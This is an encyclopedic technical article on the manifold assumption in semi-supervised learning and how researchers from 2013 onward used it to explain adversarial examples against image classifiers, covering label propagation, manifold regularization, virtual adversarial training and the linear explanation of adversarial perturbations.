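# The manifold assumption in semi-supervised learning and its use in explaining and defending against adversarial examples

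## What the manifold assumption and adversarial examples are

The manifold assumption is the hypothesis in machine learning that natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A photograph or a recording of speech consists of thousands of numbers, so that space has thousands of dimensions. The assumption became a standard premise of semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained classifier misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. From 2013 researchers used the manifold assumption to explain why such inputs exist, and later to build defences against them.

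### Images as points in a space

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), so 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers describe it completely. The image is then a single point in a space with 3,072 axes. This space of all possible inputs is called the ambient space, and $D$ is its dimension. Almost none of its points look like recognisable images, and setting all 3,072 values at random would produce coloured static. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) write in their survey *Adversarial Examples* that learning algorithms work on the premise that most of the space consists of invalid inputs and that the interesting inputs lie in a collection of manifolds.

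A manifold is, loosely, a smooth surface with any number of dimensions. For example, a flat page has $D = 2$ dimensions, but a point on a curve drawn on it can move only forwards or backwards along the curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension $d$ is therefore 1. Its codimension, $D - d$, is the number of independent directions leading off it, which is also 1. In a room, a sheet of paper has $d = 2$ and codimension 1, and a thread has $d = 1$ and codimension 2. Bending the sheet changes neither number, but rolling it up can bring two points close together through the air while they stay far apart along the paper.

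For images, the codimension is very large. Handwritten 3s differ in slant, thickness, size, position and some other respects, and each independent way of varying is one direction along the manifold. Suppose, for illustration, that there are thirty such directions. Then $d = 30$, and the other 3,042 directions lead off the manifold. A small step in a random direction would have, on average, about 1% of its squared length along the manifold and the rest away from it. Estimates of $d$ for real image collections are also far below $D$.

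### Three claims under one name

Semi-supervised learning exists because labels are expensive. In their textbook *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, Zhu and Goldberg (2009) cite a collection of telephone speech that took experts up to 400 hours to transcribe, sound by sound, for each hour recorded. Unlabelled recordings cost almost nothing, but they don't show which label goes with which input, so they can help only if the position of the inputs carries some information about the labels. The field's assumptions differ on what that information is.

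Chapelle (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, the opening chapter of an edited volume, sets out the assumptions behind semi-supervised learning. The smoothness assumption of ordinary supervised learning is that points close together should have similar outputs. The semi-supervised version requires this only where data are dense, so labels may change abruptly where data are sparse. The cluster assumption is a special case in which points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another, should run through a region with little data. Zhu and Goldberg illustrate the benefit with points on a line. With one negative example at −1 and one positive example at 1, the natural boundary is 0. When many unlabelled points are added, they form two groups with a gap near 0.4, and the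 boundary moves there.

Chapelle's chapter next introduces the manifold assumption proper, which is that the data lie roughly on a low-dimensional manifold. We call this the *low-dimension claim*. Volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and so does the number of examples an algorithm needs to estimate how densely data fill a space. An algorithm that can work in $d$ dimensions instead of $D$ avoids much of this increase. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, points out that the claim assumes nothing about how labels depend on inputs. The survey also reports an analysis in which knowing the manifold brings no advantage in minimax rates, the best guaranteed speed at which error falls as labelled examples accumulate. Zhu and Goldberg use an invented example to show why the position of the data cannot determine the labels. They plot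 the weight and height of 100 aliens and classify them by sex, then by age. The points are identical in both tasks, but the boundaries are quite different.

Inferring labels from the positions of data points requires a further assumption, usually that labels vary slowly along the manifold. This is the smoothness assumption with distance measured along the manifold instead of straight through the ambient space. Semi-supervised methods that join neighbouring points into a graph rely on it.

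The stronger *separate-manifolds claim* is that each class has its own manifold, called its class manifold, and that the class manifolds do not touch. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) uses the standard toy example of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one per class, with three labelled points on each. Each crescent lies close to a curve ($d = 1$), and the space between them is empty. If the claim is true, labels are constant on each class manifold rather than merely varying slowly along it.

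People easily confuse the three, partly because they are related. *A survey on semi-supervised learning* (van Engelen and Hoos, 2020) describes the field's basic assumptions as closely connected. Work on adversarial examples borrowed the claim that different classes lie on separate manifolds. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2017) states the manifold assumption as the premise that natural data lie on or near separate low-dimensional manifolds for different classes, and credits it to Zhu and Goldberg's textbook. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) likewise gives each class its own submanifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) formalizes the idea with $C$ classes and $C$ manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{M}_C$, usually of high codimension.

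The cited source supports the defence papers slightly less than their attribution suggests. In their chapter on graph methods, Zhu and Goldberg remark more loosely that a dataset can consist of multiple manifolds, and they present well-separated classes as the assumption of a different family of methods. *Multi-Manifold Semi-Supervised Learning* (Goldberg and Zhu, 2009), from the same year, proposed an algorithm that separates the manifolds and then runs supervised learning within each resulting set. The second step would be mostly unnecessary if every manifold held a single class.

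It is far from obvious that the strong version holds for real images. Chapelle illustrates the cluster assumption with the boundary between handwritten 0s and 1s. A point on that boundary would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. The cluster assumption only needs such digits to be rare, but the separate-manifolds claim needs them not to exist, or at least to be so scarce that one can ignore the bridge they form between the two classes.

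### Classifiers and confidence

A classifier is a function that assigns one of $k$ classes to every point of the ambient space, including the static. Its answers divide the space into decision regions, and the decision boundary separates them. A neural network classifier arrives at its answer in two stages. It first computes one real number per class, the logits $Z_1(x), \ldots, Z_k(x)$. The softmax function then turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

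$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $F_i(x)$, and that value is the classifier's confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax output is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the confidence above 0.9999 without changing the predicted class. Confidence is computed from the logits alone, so it need not match how often the network is right. Softmax also has no output for "none of these", so the class probabilities add up to 1 even for a picture of static.

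### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is a point $x' = x + \delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, where $x$ is an input with true class $y$ and the perturbation $\delta$ is small enough to leave the true class unchanged. Serban and colleagues list the three measures of perturbation size in common use. $L_0$ is the number of values changed, $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between $x$ and $x'$, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. $L_\infty$ matters most for the image experiments described below.

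A typical limit is $L_\infty \le 8/255$. Image files store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so each value can change by at most 8 of the original steps. A change this small is hard to see, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, giving the perturbation an $L_2$ length of up to $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, compared with 1 for switching a single colour value from fully off to fully on.

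The points whose distance from a class manifold is within the perturbation limit form a tube around it. The tube has all $D$ dimensions even when the manifold has few. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* defines a classifier as robust if it is correct throughout each tube, not just on the manifold inside. If two class manifolds come closer than twice the limit, their tubes overlap and no classifier can be correct throughout both. A tube includes the manifold, but most of its points lie off it. Adversarial examples are therefore divided into on-manifold examples, which an attacker constrains to stay on the data manifold, and off-manifold examples, which leave it.

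Random noise within the limit seldom fools a good classifier, so attackers search for a change that does, usually with the gradient. The gradient shows how a small change to each input value would change the classifier's error. A gradient-based attack adjusts the input to increase the error and leaves the network's parameters fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the parameters and reduce the error. The common version, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that increases the error and, if the point has strayed beyond the limit, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a study with artificial data on spheres, ran up to 1,000 such steps of size 0.01 and returned the point to its sphere after each one.

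The same paper notes that finding the nearest error is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always succeeds. So an attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack within a stated limit. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

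Some defences look strong because they make the gradients useless to the attacker, even though the adversarial examples are still there. This is called gradient masking. The softmax example above shows one way it can happen. Multiplying all logits by a large constant leaves every predicted class, and so the decision boundary, unchanged. But it pushes the confidence so close to 1 that the usual error measure is almost flat around the input, and for large constants computer arithmetic rounds its slope to zero. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) documents a related effect in text classifiers. Models with extremely high or extremely low confidence appeared more robust under several standard attacks. According to the paper, the extreme confidence disrupted the attacks' search, and the models were still susceptible.

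The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. Against the inflated logits, the tester would divide by the constant. Wu and colleagues, whose defence relies on adversarial points having low confidence, rewrote two standard attacks to search for high-confidence errors. Robust accuracy measured only with attacks designed for undefended networks is weak evidence that a defence works.

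### Training against the worst perturbation

The most direct defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training procedure. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it the form that became standard in 2017:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $P$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and their labels $y$. The set $S$ contains the allowed perturbations, for example all $\delta$ with no entry larger in magnitude than 8/255. The loss $L$ measures error, usually with the cross-entropy, $-\log F_y(x+\delta)$, which is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $P$, in practice over the training set.

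For each training input, the inner maximum selects the perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimum is over the network's parameters and lowers the average of these worst-case losses. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent, and each update takes several times as much computation as in ordinary training. The objective does not involve a manifold, and the set $S$ extends equally in all $D$ directions, both along the data and away from them.

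### What the assumption leaves open

Even if the separate-manifolds claim is exactly true and a classifier is right at every point of every class manifold, its behaviour a short distance off the manifolds is still undetermined. For example, suppose all data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class around $u = 1$ and the other around $u = -1$, so the vertical coordinate $v$ is always 0. The classifier computes the score $u + cv$ and chooses the first class when the score is positive. Since $v = 0$ for all data, every value of $c$ gives the same perfect accuracy and the same loss. With $c = 0$, the point (1, 0) has to move a distance of 1 to cross the boundary. With $c = 100$, a move of just over 0.01, almost perpendicular to the axis, is enough. The data give no reason to prefer either value of $c$, and an image classifier may have thousands of directions like $v$ in which the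 data do not vary.

Researchers in semi-supervised learning knew about this freedom. Zhu and Goldberg observe that penalizing label differences between connected points in the graph constrains the learned function only at the training points, so they add a second penalty to keep it from varying too sharply elsewhere. They wanted to predict well on new natural inputs, which are assumed to lie near the training points, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

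Later accounts often fill the gap by adding a premise about the classifier itself. Serban and colleagues include in the manifold assumption that the learned function varies only along manifolds or from one manifold to another, which the classifier with $c = 100$ plainly violates. Wu and colleagues write more cautiously that if a good network approximates the class manifolds well, it should *ideally* be confident on them and not be confident far away. Neither property follows from the position of the data, so whether trained networks have them is an empirical question.

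## Semi-supervised learning on manifolds, 2002–2018

Unlabelled data help under the manifold assumption because they show which points are close along the manifold. If labels change slowly along it, a labelled example is evidence about the labels of its nearest neighbours, which are in turn evidence about the labels of their own neighbours. An algorithm can therefore infer labels for points far from any labelled example through a chain of close neighbours. A few labelled examples alone are too far apart in the ambient space to form such a chain.

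### Label propagation

In 2002 Mikhail Belkin and Partha Niyogi joined neighbouring examples into a graph and fitted the known labels with the few smoothest functions on it. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, kept the graph but let the labels spread through it directly, a method usually known as label propagation. Every example becomes a node, and the edge between examples $i$ and $j$ has the weight

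$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\sum_{a=1}^{D} \frac{(x_{ia}-x_{ja})^2}{\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

which is near 1 for almost identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The constants $\sigma_a$ set how fast it falls. The algorithm gives each node a number $f_i$. It holds the labelled nodes at +1 or −1 (the paper uses 1 and 0) and chooses the remaining values to minimize

$$E(f) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

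The objective penalises a difference in value between two connected nodes more when the edge between them has a larger weight. At the minimum, each unlabelled node's value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values, and its sign gives the predicted class.

Suppose six points form a chain, with the left end labelled +1 and the right end labelled −1. There is a sparse gap in the middle, so the five links have weights 1, 1, 0.1, 1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a graph behaves like an electrical circuit in which each weight is a conductance. Resistance is the inverse of conductance, so the links have resistances 1, 1, 10, 1 and 1, or 14 in total. The labels set the ends 2 volts apart, so each unit of resistance takes up 2/14, or 1/7, of a volt, and the weak link takes up 10/7. The middle row below gives the result.

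| Weights of the five links | Values at the six points |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −1 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.857, 0.714, −0.714, −0.857, −1 |
| 1, 0.1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.857, −0.571, −0.714, −0.857, −1 |

The boundary falls in the gap. Because the gap is also the midpoint of this chain, equal weights would put the boundary in the same place, but with less decisive values on either side. The last row shows the effect of the gap more clearly, because the boundary moves with the weak link and the third point becomes negative even though it is fewer steps from the positive end. The gap need not be very wide. If ordinary neighbours are a distance $\sigma$ apart, the link across a gap 1.8 times as long has a tenth of the weight of an ordinary link.

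For larger graphs, the same calculation can be written with matrices. Let $W$ be the matrix of weights and $G$ the diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the row sums of $W$. The matrix $\Delta = G - W$ is called the graph Laplacian, and $E(f) = f^{\top}\Delta f$. If the subscripts $u$ and $l$ denote the unlabelled and labelled nodes, the solution is $f_u = (G_{uu} - W_{uu})^{-1} W_{ul} f_l$.

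The method beat the baselines by a wide margin on messages from internet newsgroups. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because replies quote earlier messages, so a chain of quotations connects two messages in a thread even if they have few words in common. The method had more trouble separating handwritten 1s from 2s. Classifying each image by the sign of the algorithm's output labelled most images as 1s, because distance between pixel values was a poor guide to which digits belong together. Rescaling the outputs to match the expected proportion of each class improved the results. The researchers also let the algorithm learn a separate $\sigma_a$ for each of the 256 pixels, which raised the sign rule's accuracy from 94.7% to 98.0% with 92 labelled images out of 2,200. The unlabelled data were therefore useful only when the graph reflected the classes reasonably well, and nothing in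 the unlabelled data guarantees that it does.

### Manifold regularization

Label propagation assigns values only to the nodes of its graph and has no rule for an image that arrives later. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, instead learned a function $f$ defined on the whole ambient space. With $l$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled examples, they minimized

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} V(x_i,y_i,f) \;+\; \gamma_A \lVert f\rVert_K^2 \;+\; \frac{\gamma_I}{(l+u)^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{l+u} W_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)^2$$

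$V$ is the loss on the labelled examples, for instance the squared error $(y_i - f(x_i))^2$. Unlike label propagation, this loss allows $f$ to differ slightly from a given label if doing so reduces the other two terms enough.

The middle term penalizes functions that vary sharply anywhere in the ambient space, and the constant $\gamma_A$ sets the strength of this penalty. The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. The solution has the form $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$, a weighted sum of similarities to all labelled and unlabelled examples, and its squared norm $\lVert f\rVert_K^2$ is $\alpha^{\top}K\alpha$.

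The last term is label propagation's energy, up to a constant factor. Given enough data and suitable weights, it approximates the average squared slope of $f$ *along the manifold*, and $\gamma_I$ sets the term's strength. In practice, one joins each example to its nearest neighbours, forms the Laplacian, chooses a kernel and the two constants, and solves for the $\alpha_i$. With squared loss, the last step is a single system of linear equations, and the time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of examples.

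Belkin and colleagues kept the ambient penalty partly because a finite sample doesn't determine the manifold, so the problem would have no stable solution without it, and partly in case the manifold assumption fails. The penalty also determines $c$ in the earlier example of the score $u + cv$, where all data have $v = 0$, so every value of $c$ fits equally well and gives the same graph term. With the dot product as the kernel, the squared norm is $1 + c^2$, so any positive $\gamma_A$ makes $c = 0$ optimal, which is also the most robust choice.

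Belkin and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that penalized the slope of $f$ in all directions, and wrote that smoothness perpendicular to the manifold "is irrelevant to classification or regression". This is correct for natural inputs that lie on the manifold. Their experiments tested only such inputs, and the gains were large. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 50 labelled and 1,957 unlabelled images, their method had an error of 12.7% on the unlabelled images, compared with 23.6% for a standard support vector machine. The transductive support vector machine, a rival semi-supervised method, did worse than the standard one, at 26.5%.

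### When unlabelled data provably help

Success on digits doesn't show that the manifold assumption was the reason. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) calls the conditions under which such assumptions improve predictions "surprisingly elusive", and for several years theoretical results seemed to contradict each other.

In *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression*, Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) studied predicting a number from an input. For functions of $D$-dimensional inputs with well-behaved second derivatives, the best guaranteed squared error from $n$ labelled examples falls in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+D)}$. With $D = 3{,}072$, halving the error takes $2^{769}$ times as many labels. If the data lie on a manifold of dimension $d$, the exponent becomes $-4/(4+d)$, and with $d = 30$ halving the error takes about 360 times as many labels.

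Lafferty and Wasserman proved that an ordinary supervised method, local linear regression, achieves the better rate without unlabelled data, at least for $d \ge 4$ and up to logarithmic factors. The better rate is therefore a weaker argument for learning the manifold from unlabelled data than it seems. Local linear regression fits a linear function to the labelled examples within some radius of the input. If the data lie on a manifold, the number of examples inside that radius depends on $d$ rather than $D$, whether or not the algorithm uses any information about the manifold. It can choose the radius by testing several on held-out labelled examples.

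They also proved that adding a Laplacian penalty to kernel regression, another standard method, does not improve the rate at which the error falls. They concluded that the usual explanations for the success of semi-supervised learning were wrong. However, the theorem concerns the rate as the number of labels grows without limit, so it is compatible with a large gain at 50 labels.

Lafferty and Wasserman did find conditions under which unlabelled data improve the rate, all of which assume a closer relation between the labels and the density of the data. In the simplest case, the data form separate clusters and the target hardly varies within each. Unlabelled data identify the clusters, and the learner averages the labels in each one. For a cluster that contains a fraction $\pi$ of the data, the squared error is then of order $1/(n\pi)$ plus a term for the variation inside the cluster. The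 rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

Niyogi (2013), in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, replied with a family of problems that no supervised method can learn reliably. The data lie on a closed curve, with one half labelled +1 and the other −1. Part of the curve is a row of $2n$ short segments, whose positions are the same in every problem. Thin links connect each segment to either the positive or the negative half, and the family includes every possible combination of these connections. A learner's $n$ labelled examples cover at most half of the segments and, because the links are so short, probably none of the links. The learner can only guess the labels of the remaining segments, so its worst-case error stays above a fixed constant however large $n$ is. With unlimited unlabelled data, a learner can trace the links, and its error is at most $2\sqrt{3\log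 n / n}$.

Both results are correct because they fix the manifold and the number of labels in different orders. Lafferty and Wasserman fix the manifold and let the labels accumulate until there are enough to reveal every link. Niyogi fixes the number of labels first and then picks a manifold too intricate for them. In a further theorem, Niyogi limits how sharply the manifold may bend and how close it may come to itself. Under these limits, for any number $N$, there is a class of problems in which the supervised learner does badly with fewer than $N$ labels, though it catches up with far more than $N$. Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, this catching up may not matter in practice. The theorem leaves open whether real image collections are anything like this curve.

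### Class manifolds that nearly touch or cross

*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) reconciled the two views by comparing the gap between clusters with the typical distance between examples. In their model, clusters fill regions of the ambient space, and the target is smooth within each region but can jump between them.

| How the clusters lie | Do unlabelled data help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
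| Gap wider than the spacing of labelled examples | No | The labelled examples already reveal the gap |
| Gap narrower than that, but wider than the spacing of unlabelled examples | Yes | Only the unlabelled examples reveal the gap |
| Gap or overlap smaller than the spacing of unlabelled examples | No | Neither set of examples can resolve it |
| Overlap larger than the spacing of unlabelled examples | Yes | The density of the data jumps at the edge of the overlap |

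In a unit square, 100 labelled examples are about 0.1 apart and 100 million unlabelled ones about 0.0001 apart, so unlabelled data would help with gaps roughly between 0.0001 and 0.1 wide. So many unlabelled examples are needed here because the guarantee assumes far more than $n^{2D}$ of them, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples and $D$ is the dimension. With 100 labels in ten dimensions, $n^{2D}$ is $10^{40}$. This condition is sufficient, and practical methods have clearly managed with less, but the theorem can't explain how.

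The third row describes classes that nearly touch. Singh and colleagues designed their method to roughly match the guarantee for supervised learning in this case. Plain label propagation has no such safeguard. If the weak link in the six-point chain has the same weight as the others, the algorithm places the boundary halfway between the two labelled ends, regardless of where the true boundary is.

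Crossing manifolds cause a similar problem even with unlimited data. If two classes lie on the two strokes of an X, the nearest neighbours of an example near the centre include members of both classes, so a graph based on distance joins the strokes and labels spread from one to the other. One response is to separate the manifolds before learning, as Goldberg and Zhu's algorithm does. No classifier can always be right at the crossing itself, because the two classes share the same inputs there. Singh and colleagues only conjectured that their analysis carries over from clusters to manifolds.

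### Neural networks that follow the tangents

Neural networks can use the same ideas without a graph. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011) estimated the tangents, or directions that lie along the manifold, at each training example and trained a classifier to ignore small movements in those directions.

The tangents came from an autoencoder, a network that encodes an input $x$ as a list of features $h(x)$ and then reconstructs $x$ from them. Training minimized reconstruction error plus a penalty, $\lambda\lVert J(x)\rVert^2$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to the input. The penalty makes the features less sensitive to every change in $x$, but accurate reconstruction requires them to vary with the changes that distinguish one training example from its neighbours. The features therefore stay sensitive mainly to a few directions,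 which Rifai and colleagues took to be the tangents. They found these directions with a singular value decomposition of $J(x)$, which ranks input directions by how strongly the features respond to them. A further penalty kept the directions from changing abruptly between nearby points.

They then added an output layer and trained the whole network on the labelled examples with the extra penalty

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{t \in B_x} \left\lVert \frac{\partial o}{\partial x}(x)\, t \right\rVert^2$$

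where $B_x$ is the set of tangents at $x$ and $o$ is the classifier's output. Each term measures how fast the output changes as the input moves along one tangent.

On MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, most of the tangents resembled slight shifts and rotations, which leave the digit unchanged. Rifai and colleagues concluded that the classes lie along different manifolds. The tangents are weak evidence for this because they describe the manifolds only near each image, and two class manifolds could still meet elsewhere.

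An ordinary neural network trained on 100 labelled digits had an error rate of 25.81%. Starting from the autoencoder's features lowered it to 13.47%, and adding the tangent penalty lowered it further to 12.03%, so most of the gain came from the features. With all the training labels, the full method had an error rate of 0.81%, then a record among methods without built-in knowledge of images.

### Virtual adversarial training

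Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, took a different route, inspired by the discovery of adversarial examples. Adversarial training needs the true label of every input. Their method instead compares the network's output at $x + \delta$ with its own output at $x$, so it also works on unlabelled inputs. The fuller account, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, defines the penalty at each input as

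$$R(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the list of class probabilities at $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and larger the more they differ. Training minimizes the loss on labelled examples plus the average of $R$ over all examples, labelled and unlabelled.

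To find the worst $\delta$, the algorithm first takes a random step of length $10^{-6}$ away from $\delta = 0$, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is therefore zero and gives no direction. It then computes the gradient at the new point and rescales it to length $\varepsilon$. In the experiments, four gradient steps did no better than one.

$R(x)$ is large when the decision boundary passes within $\varepsilon$ of an example, so training pushes the boundary away from the data and into the gaps. Miyato and colleagues compare the effect to label propagation. In a demonstration with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane, the labels gradually spread through each cluster.

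With 100 labelled MNIST digits, Miyato and colleagues' method had an error rate of 1.36%. The tangent classifier's 12.03% came from a different network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Miyato and colleagues' own control is a more informative comparison. It replaced the worst perturbation with a random one of the same length and had an error rate of 6.81%. Some methods based on generative models did better than both, with error rates as low as 0.93%.

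On colour images, the researchers added a term that penalizes uncertain predictions. This gave an error of 4.28% on photographed house numbers with 1,000 labels and 13.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 labels. Also training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images reduced the errors to 3.86% and 10.55%. All four were the lowest reported for their settings at the time.

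### Along the manifold or in every direction

The two neural-network methods treat the space off the manifold differently. For its best MNIST result, the tangent classifier penalized sensitivity in 15 of the 784 directions at each image. The autoencoder's training had discouraged sensitivity in the other 769, but no term in the final stage preserved this insensitivity in the classifier. Virtual adversarial training searches all 784 directions for the one that changes the prediction most. Miyato and colleagues describe it as making no explicit assumption about the input distribution; the data determine only where the smoothing takes place. For the example score $u + cv$, a tangent penalty acts along the horizontal axis and does not constrain $c$, whereas virtual adversarial training penalizes a large $c$ heavily.

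Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary images (the use of unlabelled data for robustness came later), but they also tested their CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images. It made far fewer mistakes than a network trained without the penalty, although the test used only the kind of perturbation used in training and no stronger attack. The perturbation size that gave the best accuracy on ordinary photographs was large enough to make the training images almost unrecognisable.

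## First explanations of adversarial examples, 2013–2016

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that deep networks violate the smoothness assumption around practically every image they classify correctly. For such an image, they picked a wrong class and searched for the shortest perturbation that would make the network output that class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They approximated this perturbation by minimizing a weighted sum of its length and the network's loss for the wrong class, adjusting the weighting until the perturbation was only just large enough.

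The search succeeded for every image they tried. It made AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet photo recognition competition, label assorted photographs "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, a small network with a test error of 1.64% misclassified every training image after an average change of 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of them.

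Perturbations made for one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Perturbations made for the first network and scaled up to size 0.1 fooled the second 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but also dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so that there is one near every image. This would explain how a network can do well on new images and still fail right next to each of them. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold represented by the network, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. The survey by Serban and colleagues quotes the phrase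 as referring to the data manifold, which makes the explanation sound closer to the manifold assumption than it was.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrated the analogy with the rational numbers by describing a classifier that is supposed to separate positive from negative numbers, but is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier would pass any test on random numbers, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The analogy shows that a classifier can be accurate on random inputs and still make errors arbitrarily close to every input, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

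Szegedy and colleagues offered little explanation for adversarial examples beyond the networks' high nonlinearity. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers with trained weights could amplify a change in its input. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is an upper limit for the whole network. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but because the product is only an upper limit, its large value doesn't prove that they exist.

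### Evading malware detectors

Serban and colleagues trace attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by altering the text of emails. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to attack support vector machines and neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. They first presented this work, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, in 2013, independently of Szegedy and colleagues. Their attacker starts from a malicious file and lowers the classifier's score $g(x)$ for "malicious" step by step, staying within a set distance of the original. The change doesn't have to be invisible, because nobody has to mistake the new file for the old one.

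Biggio and colleagues also noticed the freedom that later manifold explanations depend on. Where the density of the data is close to zero, training barely constrains $g$, because such regions contribute almost nothing to the average error. They treated this as a problem for the *attacker*, whose search could drift into an empty region and get stuck at a point that the classifier still labels malicious. Their remedy was to minimize

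$$g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are $n$ legitimate files, $k$ measures similarity, $h$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The term pulls the attack towards regions full of legitimate files. It is therefore an early attempt to keep adversarial examples near the data, made before anyone had proposed that they typically lie off it.

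### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was the opposite of extreme nonlinearity. Take a linear classifier with the score $w^{\top}x + b$, and let the attacker change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$. The score changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. No term can exceed $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and each reaches that limit when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, so the largest possible change is

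$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^{\top}\delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{D}|w_i| = \varepsilon m D$$

where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. With $D = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this is about $96m$. If $m = 0.05$, the score can move by 4.8, enough to take the probability of the correct class in a two-class problem from 92% to 8%. Random noise is far weaker because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude $m$ and each $\delta_i$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the typical change is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{D}$, or 0.087 here, which is 55 times smaller.

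Deep networks are not linear, but their designers make them nearly so because that makes training easier. A rectified linear unit, for instance, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack suited to a linear model should therefore work on a network too, and proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

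in the direction that raises the loss $L$. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deep network one of 89.4%. The deep network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easily visible, but people can still read the digits.

This argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer. If all networks trained on a task resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation in one direction should fool many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the deep network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Agreement was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from a learned centre. So shared linear behaviour accounts for a good part of the transfer, though not all of it.

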